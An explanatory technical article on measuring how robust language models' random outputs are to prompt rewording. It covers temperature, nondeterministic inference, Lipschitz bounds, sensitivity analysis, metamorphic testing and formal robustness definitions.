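# What it means for a language model's random outputs to be robust to the wording of the prompt, and how to measure it

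## What does a language model produce, and where does the randomness come from?

Prompt robustness is the degree to which a language model's behaviour stays the same when someone rewords a request without changing its meaning. A language model is a program that takes a text, the *prompt*, and continues it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that developers have trained further to continue a question with an answer. Researchers test these models on benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule), use them to label texts in social science, and question them to find out which values their answers express. In each case, the researcher has to choose a wording, and another researcher with the same purpose might have chosen a different one.

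The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to measure because the same model can give different answers when it receives the same prompt twice.

### Tokens and the output distribution

Language models work on *tokens*, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* estimates that a token for its Claude models covers about 3.5 English characters. Models split text differently, even when they come from the same company. Claude Sonnet 5 has a new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that produces roughly 30% more tokens for the same text, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

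Given a prompt, the model computes one number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the model produces a token that marks the end, or until the response hits a length limit. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_L)$ for the response, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole response is then a product of next-token probabilities:

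$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

If the first token has probability 0.8 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the two-token response has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Every factor depends on the prompt $x$, so changing the prompt can change the probabilities at every step.

A language model's *output distribution* is the set of probabilities of all possible responses to one prompt under fixed settings. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, treat a model as a function that maps each prompt to such a distribution, so any response a user sees is a single draw from it. The distribution is too large to write out in full. Even with a fairly small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{450}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Researchers therefore estimate it from samples,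 usually after grouping responses that mean the same thing. Rauba and colleagues give the example of two sentences that both recommend targeted radiation therapy in different words. The model may assign them quite different probabilities, but a doctor would take the same advice from either.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

*Temperature* is a setting that makes the choice of the next token more or less random. With logits $z_i$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

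$$P(i, T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ this gives the model's unmodified probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of them to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model can continue "The capital of Australia is" with only three tokens: Canberra, with probability 0.6, Sydney, with 0.3, and Melbourne, with 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 raises each probability to the power 1/0.5 = 2, which gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.46, gives the new probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

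| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.0007 |
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software instead takes the most likely token every time, which is called *greedy decoding*. Drawing a token at random according to the probabilities is called *sampling*. Two other settings restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Top-k keeps a fixed number of them, and top-p keeps just enough to reach a given total probability. All of these settings affect the output distribution, so a model that is robust to rewording at one temperature may not be robust at another.

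Greedy decoding, which many evaluations use to get rid of the randomness, hides the model's uncertainty without removing it, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The output is the same whether the most likely token is slightly or far more probable than the next. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, an early greedy choice can also commit the model to an answer it would seldom give under sampling. Suppose a model opens its reasoning in one of two ways. The first has probability 0.55 and leads to the answer 12 in 60% of cases and to 15 in the other 40%. The second has probability 0.45 and always leads to 15. Sampling at temperature 1 then gives 15 about two-thirds of the time (0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.67), but greedy decoding takes the first opening, follows it to the more likely ending,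 and returns 12 every time.

Many current commercial models no longer let users set the temperature, so anyone who studies them has to sample. Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5 sets the temperature to anything but its default. OpenAI's GPT-5 doesn't let users set it either, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). The documentation for Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, marks temperature as unmodifiable for one group of models.

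### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same output

A model should return the same text each time under greedy decoding with every other setting fixed, but Anthropic warns its users that the text may still vary. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) distinguishes this unintentional randomness from the randomness that temperature sampling adds intentionally.

Some of the randomness starts with rounding. Computers store fractional numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order in which a machine adds numbers can change the total. In standard floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. A language model adds a vast number of products for every token. The resulting errors are mostly tiny and harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied for the highest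 score, a tiny error can change which one ranks first. The model then continues from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes differences in the order of addition between identical requests to batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums. Because the load on the server varies, the same request goes through slightly different arithmetic at different times. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, instead point to the GPU's parallel threads, whose scheduling can change the order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results down to the last bit.

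The company tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers replaced the GPU routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, which is strong evidence that batching was the main cause in that set-up. The replacement routines are slower. In a separate timing test on a smaller model, a run that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the open-source engine SGLang adopted the same routines.

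Changing the hardware can also change benchmark scores. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on the same prompts under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. In FP32, a more precise 32-bit format, the standard deviation was zero. At one point where two runs chose different words, the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%.

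Nine points is the extreme case. AIME'24 has 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points, and this model writes long chains of reasoning in which a small early difference can affect much of what follows. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was about one point, even though more than 90% of the responses diverged at some point in the text.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, held the hardware fixed and changed only the number format, from BF16 to FP16 (both 16-bit). Depending on the model and benchmark, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced a different output. For one small model, they examined 59 diverging prompts closely, and in 30 of them the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16. Standard reproducibility settings made repeated runs identical within each format but did not remove the difference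 between formats. Perfect agreement between repeated runs on one machine therefore doesn't guarantee that the result can be reproduced on another.

The problem also occurs at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities across repeated runs and found that numerical effects noticeably shift probabilities that lie between 0.1 and 0.9, but shift those near 0 or 1 much less. The output distribution therefore varies slightly from run to run. This variation adds to *sampling noise*, the differences between responses to one prompt that come only from random generation.

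### Four things to look at

Studies of prompts often report changes in "the output", which can mean any of four things. Rewording a prompt may change one of them but not another.

Each prompt has its own output distribution. For a question with a right answer, the most useful property of that distribution is $q$, the total probability of all correct responses. A single sampled response is a draw from the distribution and is either right or wrong. If $q = 0.7$, three in ten responses will be wrong on average, so we can learn little about the model from one wrong response.

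A benchmark score is an average over *items*, the separate questions, texts or cases in a test. In the notation of Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a model that earns $A(x_i)$ on question $x_i$ has the score

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A(x_i)$$

where $A(x_i)$ is typically 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Averaging cancels a good deal of noise, but it can also cancel real changes. When the researchers behind *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* ran GPT-5 three times on the same task, the success rate stayed close to 96% each time, yet for 10 of the 43 requirements the number of valid test cases differed between runs.

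Finally, someone draws a conclusion from the scores, for instance that one model is better than another. A small change in the scores can reverse that conclusion if the models were close, while even a large change can leave it unchanged if both models' scores shift by similar amounts.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's output distribution and its greedy score while leaving its expected score under sampling the same. Consider a made-up case with two yes-or-no items. Under the first wording, the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.9 on item one and 0.3 on item two. Under the second wording, both probabilities are 0.6. The probability of a correct answer shifts by 0.3 on each item, but the expected score under sampling stays at 0.6. Greedy decoding gets only item one right under the first wording and both items right under the second, so the greedy score rises from 50% to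 100%.

### Kinds of prompt variation

A *prompt variant* is one of several wordings or formats meant to pose the same task. The examples below all start from the question "Which planet is largest? (A) Mars (B) Jupiter (C) Venus".

| Kind of variation | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Which plannet is  largest?" |
| Formatting | "QUESTION: Which planet is largest?", with each option on its own line |
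| Order of options | "(A) Jupiter (B) Venus (C) Mars" |
| Paraphrase | "Which of these planets is the biggest?" |
| Added context or persona | "You are an astronomy teacher.", placed before the question |

OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs the API* says that one extra space, newline or hidden character in a prompt can change the response. The prompt looks the same to a human reader, but the model receives a different sequence of tokens.

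Reordering the options moves the correct letter from B to A, so a researcher who compares letters instead of planets will record a change even though the model gave the same answer twice. Whether a persona should change the answer depends on the question. A model told to speak as an astronomy teacher or as a plumber should name the same planet, but a model told to speak as a banker or as a nurse might reasonably give different answers about tax policy. A variant is *meaning-preserving* only if it leaves the correct or intended answer unchanged under some stated criterion. For agents, which are models that use tools and work through many steps, Messing also counts the surrounding software as part of the prompt, because it supplies the standing instructions and the tools.

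*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares the effects of rewording a prompt and repeating it exactly, both at temperature 0. With exact repeats, distinct outputs made up about 24% of runs for OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% for the open model llama3.1-8b. Altering the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. A researcher who tried each wording once on gpt-4o-mini and attributed every difference to the wording would therefore have mistaken some run-to-run variation for an effect of the prompt.

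## Why do classical robustness tests not carry over directly?

Engineers and statisticians measured robustness long before language models existed. Researchers have tried to reuse three of their methods on prompts.

| Approach | Question | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Can a small change to the input change the label? | A distance between inputs; small changes that keep the right answer; one label per input |
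| Global sensitivity analysis | How much of the variation in the output comes from each input? | A known distribution of inputs; independent inputs; one number per input |
| Metamorphic testing | Do the outputs for related inputs fit together as they should? | A change whose effect on the right answer is known; a reliable way to compare outputs; repeatable outputs |

### A ball around the input

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Someone can often alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference and yet the classifier gets it wrong. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) gives the usual definition of resistance to such *adversarial examples*. A classifier $F$ is ε-locally robust at an input $x$ if, for every other input $x'$,

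$$\|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon \implies F(x) = F(x')$$

The left side measures distance, such as the straight-line distance between two photographs treated as lists of pixel values. The inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ form a ball, and the label has to stay the same throughout it.

Nobody can try every point in the ball, so proofs of robustness often rely on a limit to how fast the classifier's scores can change. The scores $f(x)$ satisfy a *Lipschitz condition* with constant $K$ if, for all pairs of inputs,

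$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le K \|x - x'\|$$

Suppose label $j$ has the highest score at $x$. With straight-line distance, it keeps the highest score at every input within $\epsilon$ of $x$ if $f_j(x) - \sqrt{2}K\epsilon > f_i(x)$ for every other label $i$. If "cat" scores 5, the runner-up "dog" scores 2 and $K = 1$, "cat" is guaranteed to keep the highest score up to a distance of $3/\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.1. With $K = 100$, the guarantee holds only up to a distance of about 0.02.

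Such guarantees tend to be too pessimistic because $K$ has to cover the worst case. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) point out that an ideal classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply at the borders between them. A single constant for the whole input space has to be large enough for those borders, so they use a separate constant for the neighbourhood of each input.

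The problem is worse for transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Self-attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded (*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, 2025). Real inputs are bounded because the vocabulary is finite, but the constant can still be too large to be useful. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025), Newhouse, Hess and Cesista trained transformers while keeping the constant below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10, a 145-million-parameter model reached 21% accuracy on internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which is too large to guarantee anything about a real change of prompt.

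Even a small constant would not help without a suitable distance between prompts. A photograph can change by a tiny amount, but the smallest possible edit to a prompt is one character. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting the word "not" is a small edit that reverses a request, while a good paraphrase may replace most of the words and leave the request as it was. Researchers can assume that a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after any small enough change, but someone has to check whether an edited prompt still means the same thing. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes that human judges rate from 1 to 5 whether a change preserves the meaning, and that researchers accept the change only if the average rating is high enough.

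*Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) adapts the ball to text by replacing its radius with two distances. The method generates variants of a programming task by swapping words for near neighbours, sorts them by distance from the original, and tests them in that order until the model writes a program that behaves differently. Suppose the variants lie at distances 1, 2 and 5, and only the last one changes the program's behaviour. The *maximal safe distance* is then 2 and the *minimal distance to failure* is 5. For photographs the two distances would coincide, but here no prompt lies between them to test.

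This repair has limits. The result depends on the measure of distance, of which the researchers consider eight, and on how they generate the variants. One of their variants asks for a Java program "to replace a specified protagonist while another character". They keep such garbled requests on purpose because real users make mistakes, but a different program in response to one isn't necessarily a failure. The procedure also treats the model as a function with one output per prompt. If sampling noise alone changed the program 5% of the time, a search through 20 harmless variants would have a 64% chance ($1 - 0.95^{20}$) of finding at least one apparent failure.

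Kersting, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy*, tried to avoid both the noise and the changes of meaning. They set the temperature to 0 and built a ball by adding one to three invisible control characters to the end of a question. They turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Their measure was the sine of the angle between the list for the original answer and the average of the lists for the answers to ten altered versions of the question. For "What is 2+2?", GPT-4 answered "4" every time, so the measure was 0. On a trick mathematics problem, GPT-4 gave several different wrong answers and the measure was 0.15. It was even higher, 0.27, for a question about what the engineer Martin Cooper is doing now, although all the answers were acceptable. It is reasonable to require a classifier's label to stay the same, but free text can vary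 a lot without getting worse.

### Measuring distance inside the model

A language model turns every prompt into a list of numbers, and distances between these lists are easy to compute. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses these distances to build a local version of the Lipschitz condition. A transformer processes a prompt in layers, and each layer produces a *hidden state*, a vector that the next layer takes as input. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi(y \mid h)$ be the probability that the next token is $y$, usually the letter of the correct answer. This probability is computed without sampling, so the same prompt always gives the same number, apart from rounding errors.

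Their derivation has two steps. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates the model by a straight line near $h_0$:

$$\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0) = \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^\top (h_1 - h_0) + O(\|h_1 - h_0\|^2)$$

The gradient $\nabla_h$ lists how strongly the log probability reacts to each number in the hidden state. Liu and Chu drop the last term, which is negligible when the two states are close. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, then gives

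$$|\log \pi(y \mid h_1) - \log \pi(y \mid h_0)| \le \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

If the right side were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give the answer nearly the same probability.

Liu and Chu ran 11 open models with 12 prompt templates on 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice benchmarks. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of distance and gradient still rose. By contrast, in an image classifier they trained, pictures of the same class mostly moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. They conclude that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, which keeps the bound high.

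The contrast is weaker than it looks. The image classifier's vectors were first scaled to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling, so some of the growth may come from the vectors getting longer.

A high bound also doesn't show that the output changes much. Cauchy–Schwarz covers the worst case, in which the hidden state moves exactly in the direction of the gradient. With a gradient of length 0.1 and a distance of 70, the bound is 7, which would allow the probability to change by a factor of about 1,100. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually almost perpendicular. If the cosine of the angle between them were 0.02, the first-order change would be 0.14, a factor of only 1.15. Liu and Chu find that, within each family of models, a higher average bound goes with a higher score on an existing measure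 of prompt sensitivity. This is weak evidence, because each family has only two or three models and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

Their steering experiment tests the role of the hidden state more directly. They ran one prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from a second prompt, and let the model continue. This makes the distance between the hidden states at that layer zero. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability between the two prompts was 2.49 without steering (a factor of about 12 in probability). The gap fell to 1.66 when they steered a quarter of the way through the model, to 1.06 at the halfway point, and to 0.73 (a factor of about 2) at three-quarters. All 11 models showed the same pattern.

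So the hidden state carries much of the difference between prompts. But the distance was zero, so by the inequality there should have been no gap, and one remained. If the swap had replaced everything that the later layers use, the rest of the computation would have been the same for both prompts. The later layers most likely still used the other tokens of the first prompt, which the bound leaves out. The better results at deeper layers are also partly a result of the experiment's design, because a later swap leaves fewer layers in which the other tokens can have an effect.

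The first-order approximation can also be unreliable for large changes. *FragileFlow* (2026), which studies changes to a model's weights instead of its prompts, gives the term that such approximations drop as $\frac{H}{2}\|u\|^2$, where $u$ is the change and $H$ limits how sharply the function curves. At a distance of 70, even a curvature of 0.01 makes this term 24.5, compared with 7 for the first-order term in the example above. Hidden-state distance doesn't track meaning reliably either. In most of Liu and Chu's comparisons, typos moved the hidden state further than paraphrases did, though a human reader would hardly notice many of the typos.

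The analysis also covers only a single next token, in models with at most 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 open models with a different internal measure and found that sensitivity falls as models get larger. The numbers from small models may therefore overstate the problem in large ones.

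### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis comes from the study of computer simulations. Instead of asking what happens near one input, it varies all the inputs at once and divides the variance of the output among them. The first-order *Sobol index* of input $X_i$ is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\left[E(Y \mid X_i)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To compute it, one fixes $X_i$ at some value, averages the output $Y$ over all the other inputs, and measures how much this average changes as $X_i$ varies. A *total index* also includes interactions, which are effects that $X_i$ has only in combination with other inputs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) applies the method to a simulation of material strength with ten parameters. One parameter alone accounted for about 70% of the variance, and its interaction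 with another for a further 6%.

For prompts, the inputs could be the template, the order of the options and the persona. The method would reveal, for example, whether a persona matters only with certain templates, which you can't find out by changing one input at a time.

But it needs a probability distribution over the inputs, and the shares depend on that distribution. Suppose a model scores 20 percentage points higher with template A than with template B, and everything else contributes a variance of 0.01. If both templates are equally common, the choice of template also contributes 0.01 ($0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.2^2$), or half of the total. If 90% of users write something like A, the choice contributes 0.0036, or about a quarter of the total, even though the model is the same. Measurements can narrow down the plausible values of a physical parameter, but there is no natural list of all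 the ways to phrase a request.

Sobol indices also assume that the inputs vary independently. Parts of a prompt often depend on each other. For example, an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D makes sense only if the options have letters. *Shapley effects* are an established way to handle this dependence. They split the joint contribution of related inputs among those inputs, and the shares still add up to the total variance. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) compares them with Sobol indices.

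Random output is harder to deal with because there are several reasonable ways to do so. Zhu and Sudret (2020) show this in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models* with a toy simulation, $Y = X_1 + X_2 \cdot Z$, where $Z$ is internal randomness and all three variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Quantity under analysis | Share of $X_1$ | Share of $X_2$ |
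|---|---|---|
| A single random output | 0.5 | 0 |
| The mean output | 1 | 0 |
| The variance of the output | 0 | 1 |
| The output for one fixed value of $Z$ | $1/(1+Z^2)$ | $Z^2/(1+Z^2)$ |

A rewording that raises the average score acts like $X_1$, while one that makes the answers more erratic without changing the average score acts like $X_2$ and can't be detected by analyzing mean scores. Fixing $Z$ requires control over the program's random numbers, which users of commercial models may not have.

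The choice of variance matters even in a simple case. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time under one prompt and 70% under another, and both prompts are equally likely. The variance between the two averages is 0.01, and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is 0.16. The prompt therefore explains about 6% of the variance in single answers but 100% of the variance in expected scores. A percentage of variance explained means little unless the researcher says which variance it refers to.

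Noise can also distort the estimates. According to *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output* (2018), even moderate noise makes the estimated indices much too high unless the analyst corrects for it. In the example above, a researcher who ran each prompt ten times and compared the two averages without correcting for noise would on average estimate the variance between prompts at 0.0175 instead of 0.01.

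Liu and Chu ran a related analysis of variance on their own data. In nine of the 11 models, the template explained more of the variation in the next token's logit than the question did. This result probably overstates how much templates affect the answers, because some of the templates end with "Answer:" while others stop after the last option, where a model might start a new line or a sentence before it gives a letter.

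### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

In software testing, an *oracle* is any means of deciding whether an output is correct, such as a list of known answers, a second program or a person. The *oracle problem* is that many programs have no oracle, or none that is practical to use. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains that language models make this problem worse because a request can have many acceptable answers, human judges may disagree about them, and people use the models for new tasks faster than anyone can label examples.

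Metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists proposed in 1998, checks how outputs relate to each other instead of whether each one is right. Patel and Hierons (2019) use the sine function as an example. Since $\sin(x) = -\sin(-x)$, a program that computes sines must return opposite numbers for 0.346 and −0.346. If it doesn't, it has a fault, and the tester can know this without knowing either value. In general, a *metamorphic relation* is a rule of the form

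$$R_i(x_1, \dots, x_n) \implies R_o(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$$

If the inputs satisfy the relation $R_i$, the outputs must satisfy the relation $R_o$. The tester transforms an input so that the original and the new version satisfy $R_i$, runs the program on both, and checks whether the outputs satisfy $R_o$. The tester can use the same pair of relations for millions of tests.

The most common rule for language models is that a change to the text that preserves its meaning should leave the answer the same. Unlike the exact relation for sines, this rule requires someone to judge whether the meaning is preserved and whether the answers are the same. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent", which should leave the label "positive" unchanged. But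 if the model returns a score for how positive the text is, a higher score for the second sentence would be sensible.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, examined how well metamorphic testing works in practice. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 usable metamorphic relations from 44 of them. They implemented 36 of these relations and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two things in a text. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the input text, so their results show how sensitive the models are to that text, not to the wording of the instructions.

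On average, 18% of the tests failed. The failure rate ranged from 0% to 80% across relations, and from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. When the researchers compared the results with the known correct answers, they found that in about 27% of tests the relation held although the model's answer to the original input was wrong, and in another 11% it failed although that answer was right. A model can be wrong in the same way twice, so passing a test is evidence of consistency, not accuracy.

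They then inspected 967 failures by hand and judged that 62% were real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation. For example, one misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a model could reasonably answer differently. Other false alarms came from the smaller language model that the researchers used to score how similar two answers were. It sometimes failed to match two ways of saying that the answer was unknown. It also treated "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when the question was how Charles II was related to Charles I. The researchers sampled equal numbers of failures from each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% isn't the share of real faults among all the failures.

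Testers can avoid some of these errors by choosing changes that are very unlikely to affect the meaning. For example, *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) tests whether changing a document's file format changes what a model does with it. Testers can also restrict the possible answers. Comparing outputs caused no false alarms in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has only three possible answers.

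### Repeated runs and statistical tests

Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine times to see whether the failures were just chance. Counting the first run, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern.

The reruns support a weaker conclusion. They included only tests that had already failed, so they can't show how many of the passed tests would fail if repeated. Suppose each of 1,000 tests fails 10% of the time. About 100 would fail the first run and be rerun. Of the 900 that passed, about 550 would fail at least once in nine more runs, but they would not be rerun. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that a fault is real. Among false alarms caused by a bad transformation, 46% failed in all ten runs, compared with 21% of the real faults, which makes sense because every run uses the same garbled question.

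One of the study's 36 relations is a control in which the model receives the same input twice and should give equivalent answers. This relation failed in 10% of cases, while the one that paraphrases the text failed in 17%. A good part of the failures after paraphrasing may therefore have nothing to do with the paraphrase, but subtracting one figure from the other would be misleading because they come from different mixes of tasks.

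A rule such as $f(x_1) = f(x_2)$ makes no sense for a random system. If a model labels a review "positive" 70% of the time and "negative" 30% of the time, two runs on the same prompt will disagree in 42% of cases ($1 - 0.7^2 - 0.3^2$). *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests* (Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues, 2007) addresses this problem for programs such as simulations, whose output is random by design. *Statistical metamorphic testing* applies hypothesis tests to relations between outputs for different inputs. The tester runs each input many times and checks whether the two sets of outputs differ by more than chance would explain.

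For prompts, the rule then becomes

$$d\big(p(\cdot \mid x_1),\, p(\cdot \mid x_2)\big) \le \delta$$

where $p(\cdot \mid x)$ is the output distribution for prompt $x$, $d$ is some measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\delta$ is a tolerance. If a reworded prompt gave "positive" 68% of the time instead of 70%, single runs would disagree in 43% of cases, almost exactly as often as with no rewording at all. A comparison of the two distributions would put the difference at two percentage points. Whether that is small enough depends on the choice of $d$ and $\delta$, which amounts to a definition of robustness for a random system.

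## What would it mean for a random system to be robust to its prompt?

One way to define robustness is to limit how much two output distributions may differ. Researchers could also limit changes in the most likely answer, the benchmark score or the conclusion of a study. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives a definition that covers all of these: robustness is the relative stability of a *target* under specific interventions on a *modifier*. The target is whatever should stay the same, and the modifier is whatever someone changes. In one of the paper's examples, a model detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The target might be the model's accuracy, and the modifier the mix of X-ray machines that supply its images.

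In symbols, a target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if

$$d_T\big(T,\; T|_{do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M$$

The *domain* $D_M$ is the set of changes under consideration, $d_T$ measures the distance between two states of the target, and $\alpha_T$ is the tolerance. The expression $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, rather than finding cases where it is already $m$. This difference matters for prompts because people who write politely may also ask easier questions, so comparing polite and curt requests in a log of conversations could mix the effect of politeness with the effect of difficulty. A researcher can avoid this by asking the same questions in both styles.

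| Part of the schema | Example for prompts |
|---|---|
| Target | The share of film reviews that a model labels correctly |
| Modifier | The wording of the instruction before each review |
| Domain | 20 paraphrases of the instruction |
| Distance | The difference in percentage points |
| Tolerance | 3 points |

The statement "the model is robust to its prompt" specifies only the modifier. Suppose the model in the table labels 90% of reviews correctly with the original instruction and between 87% and 91% with the paraphrases. It is robust with a tolerance of 3 points but not with a tolerance of 2. If an instruction in capital letters lowers its accuracy to 80%, the model is no longer robust with a tolerance of 3 points once that instruction is added to the domain. If one of the paraphrases changes the labels of 12% of the reviews, the model isn't robust with individual labels as the target,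 even though its accuracy hardly changes.

None of these choices is right in general. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much lower tolerance for a model that supports doctors' decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers. They also see little point in a universal domain, because every model does worse under some conditions.

### Four targets

Let $x_0$ be the original wording of the prompt and $V$ the chosen set of variants. Let $p_i(a \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$ to item $i$ under wording $x$, and let $S(x)$ be the model's expected score, which is the probability of a correct answer averaged over all items. Each of the four things a rewording can change then has its own definition of robustness.

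| Target | Condition for every wording $x$ in $V$ |
|---|---|
| Output distribution | $d\big(p_i(\cdot \mid x_0),\, p_i(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \delta$ for every item $i$ |
| Likeliest answer | $\arg\max_a p_i(a \mid x) = \arg\max_a p_i(a \mid x_0)$ for every item $i$ |
| Average score | $\lvert S(x) - S(x_0) \rvert \le \delta$ |
| Research conclusion | $C(x) = C(x_0)$ |

Here $\arg\max_a$ gives the most probable answer, and $C(x)$ is the conclusion a researcher would draw with wording $x$, such as "model A is better than model B". The conditions on answers and conclusions have no $\delta$, but a researcher can relax them, for example by requiring the same most probable answer on 95% of items. Greedy decoding returns the most probable answer if the answer is a single token, but it may not for longer responses, as in the earlier example where it gave 12 although 15 was more probable.

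### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence

The simplest choice for $d$ is *total variation*. If $p$ and $q$ are the distributions over answers under two prompts, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

Suppose a model labels a review positive, neutral or negative with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under one prompt and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under another. The total variation between the two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.1 + 0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.1. This is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others, in this case from positive to negative. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common.

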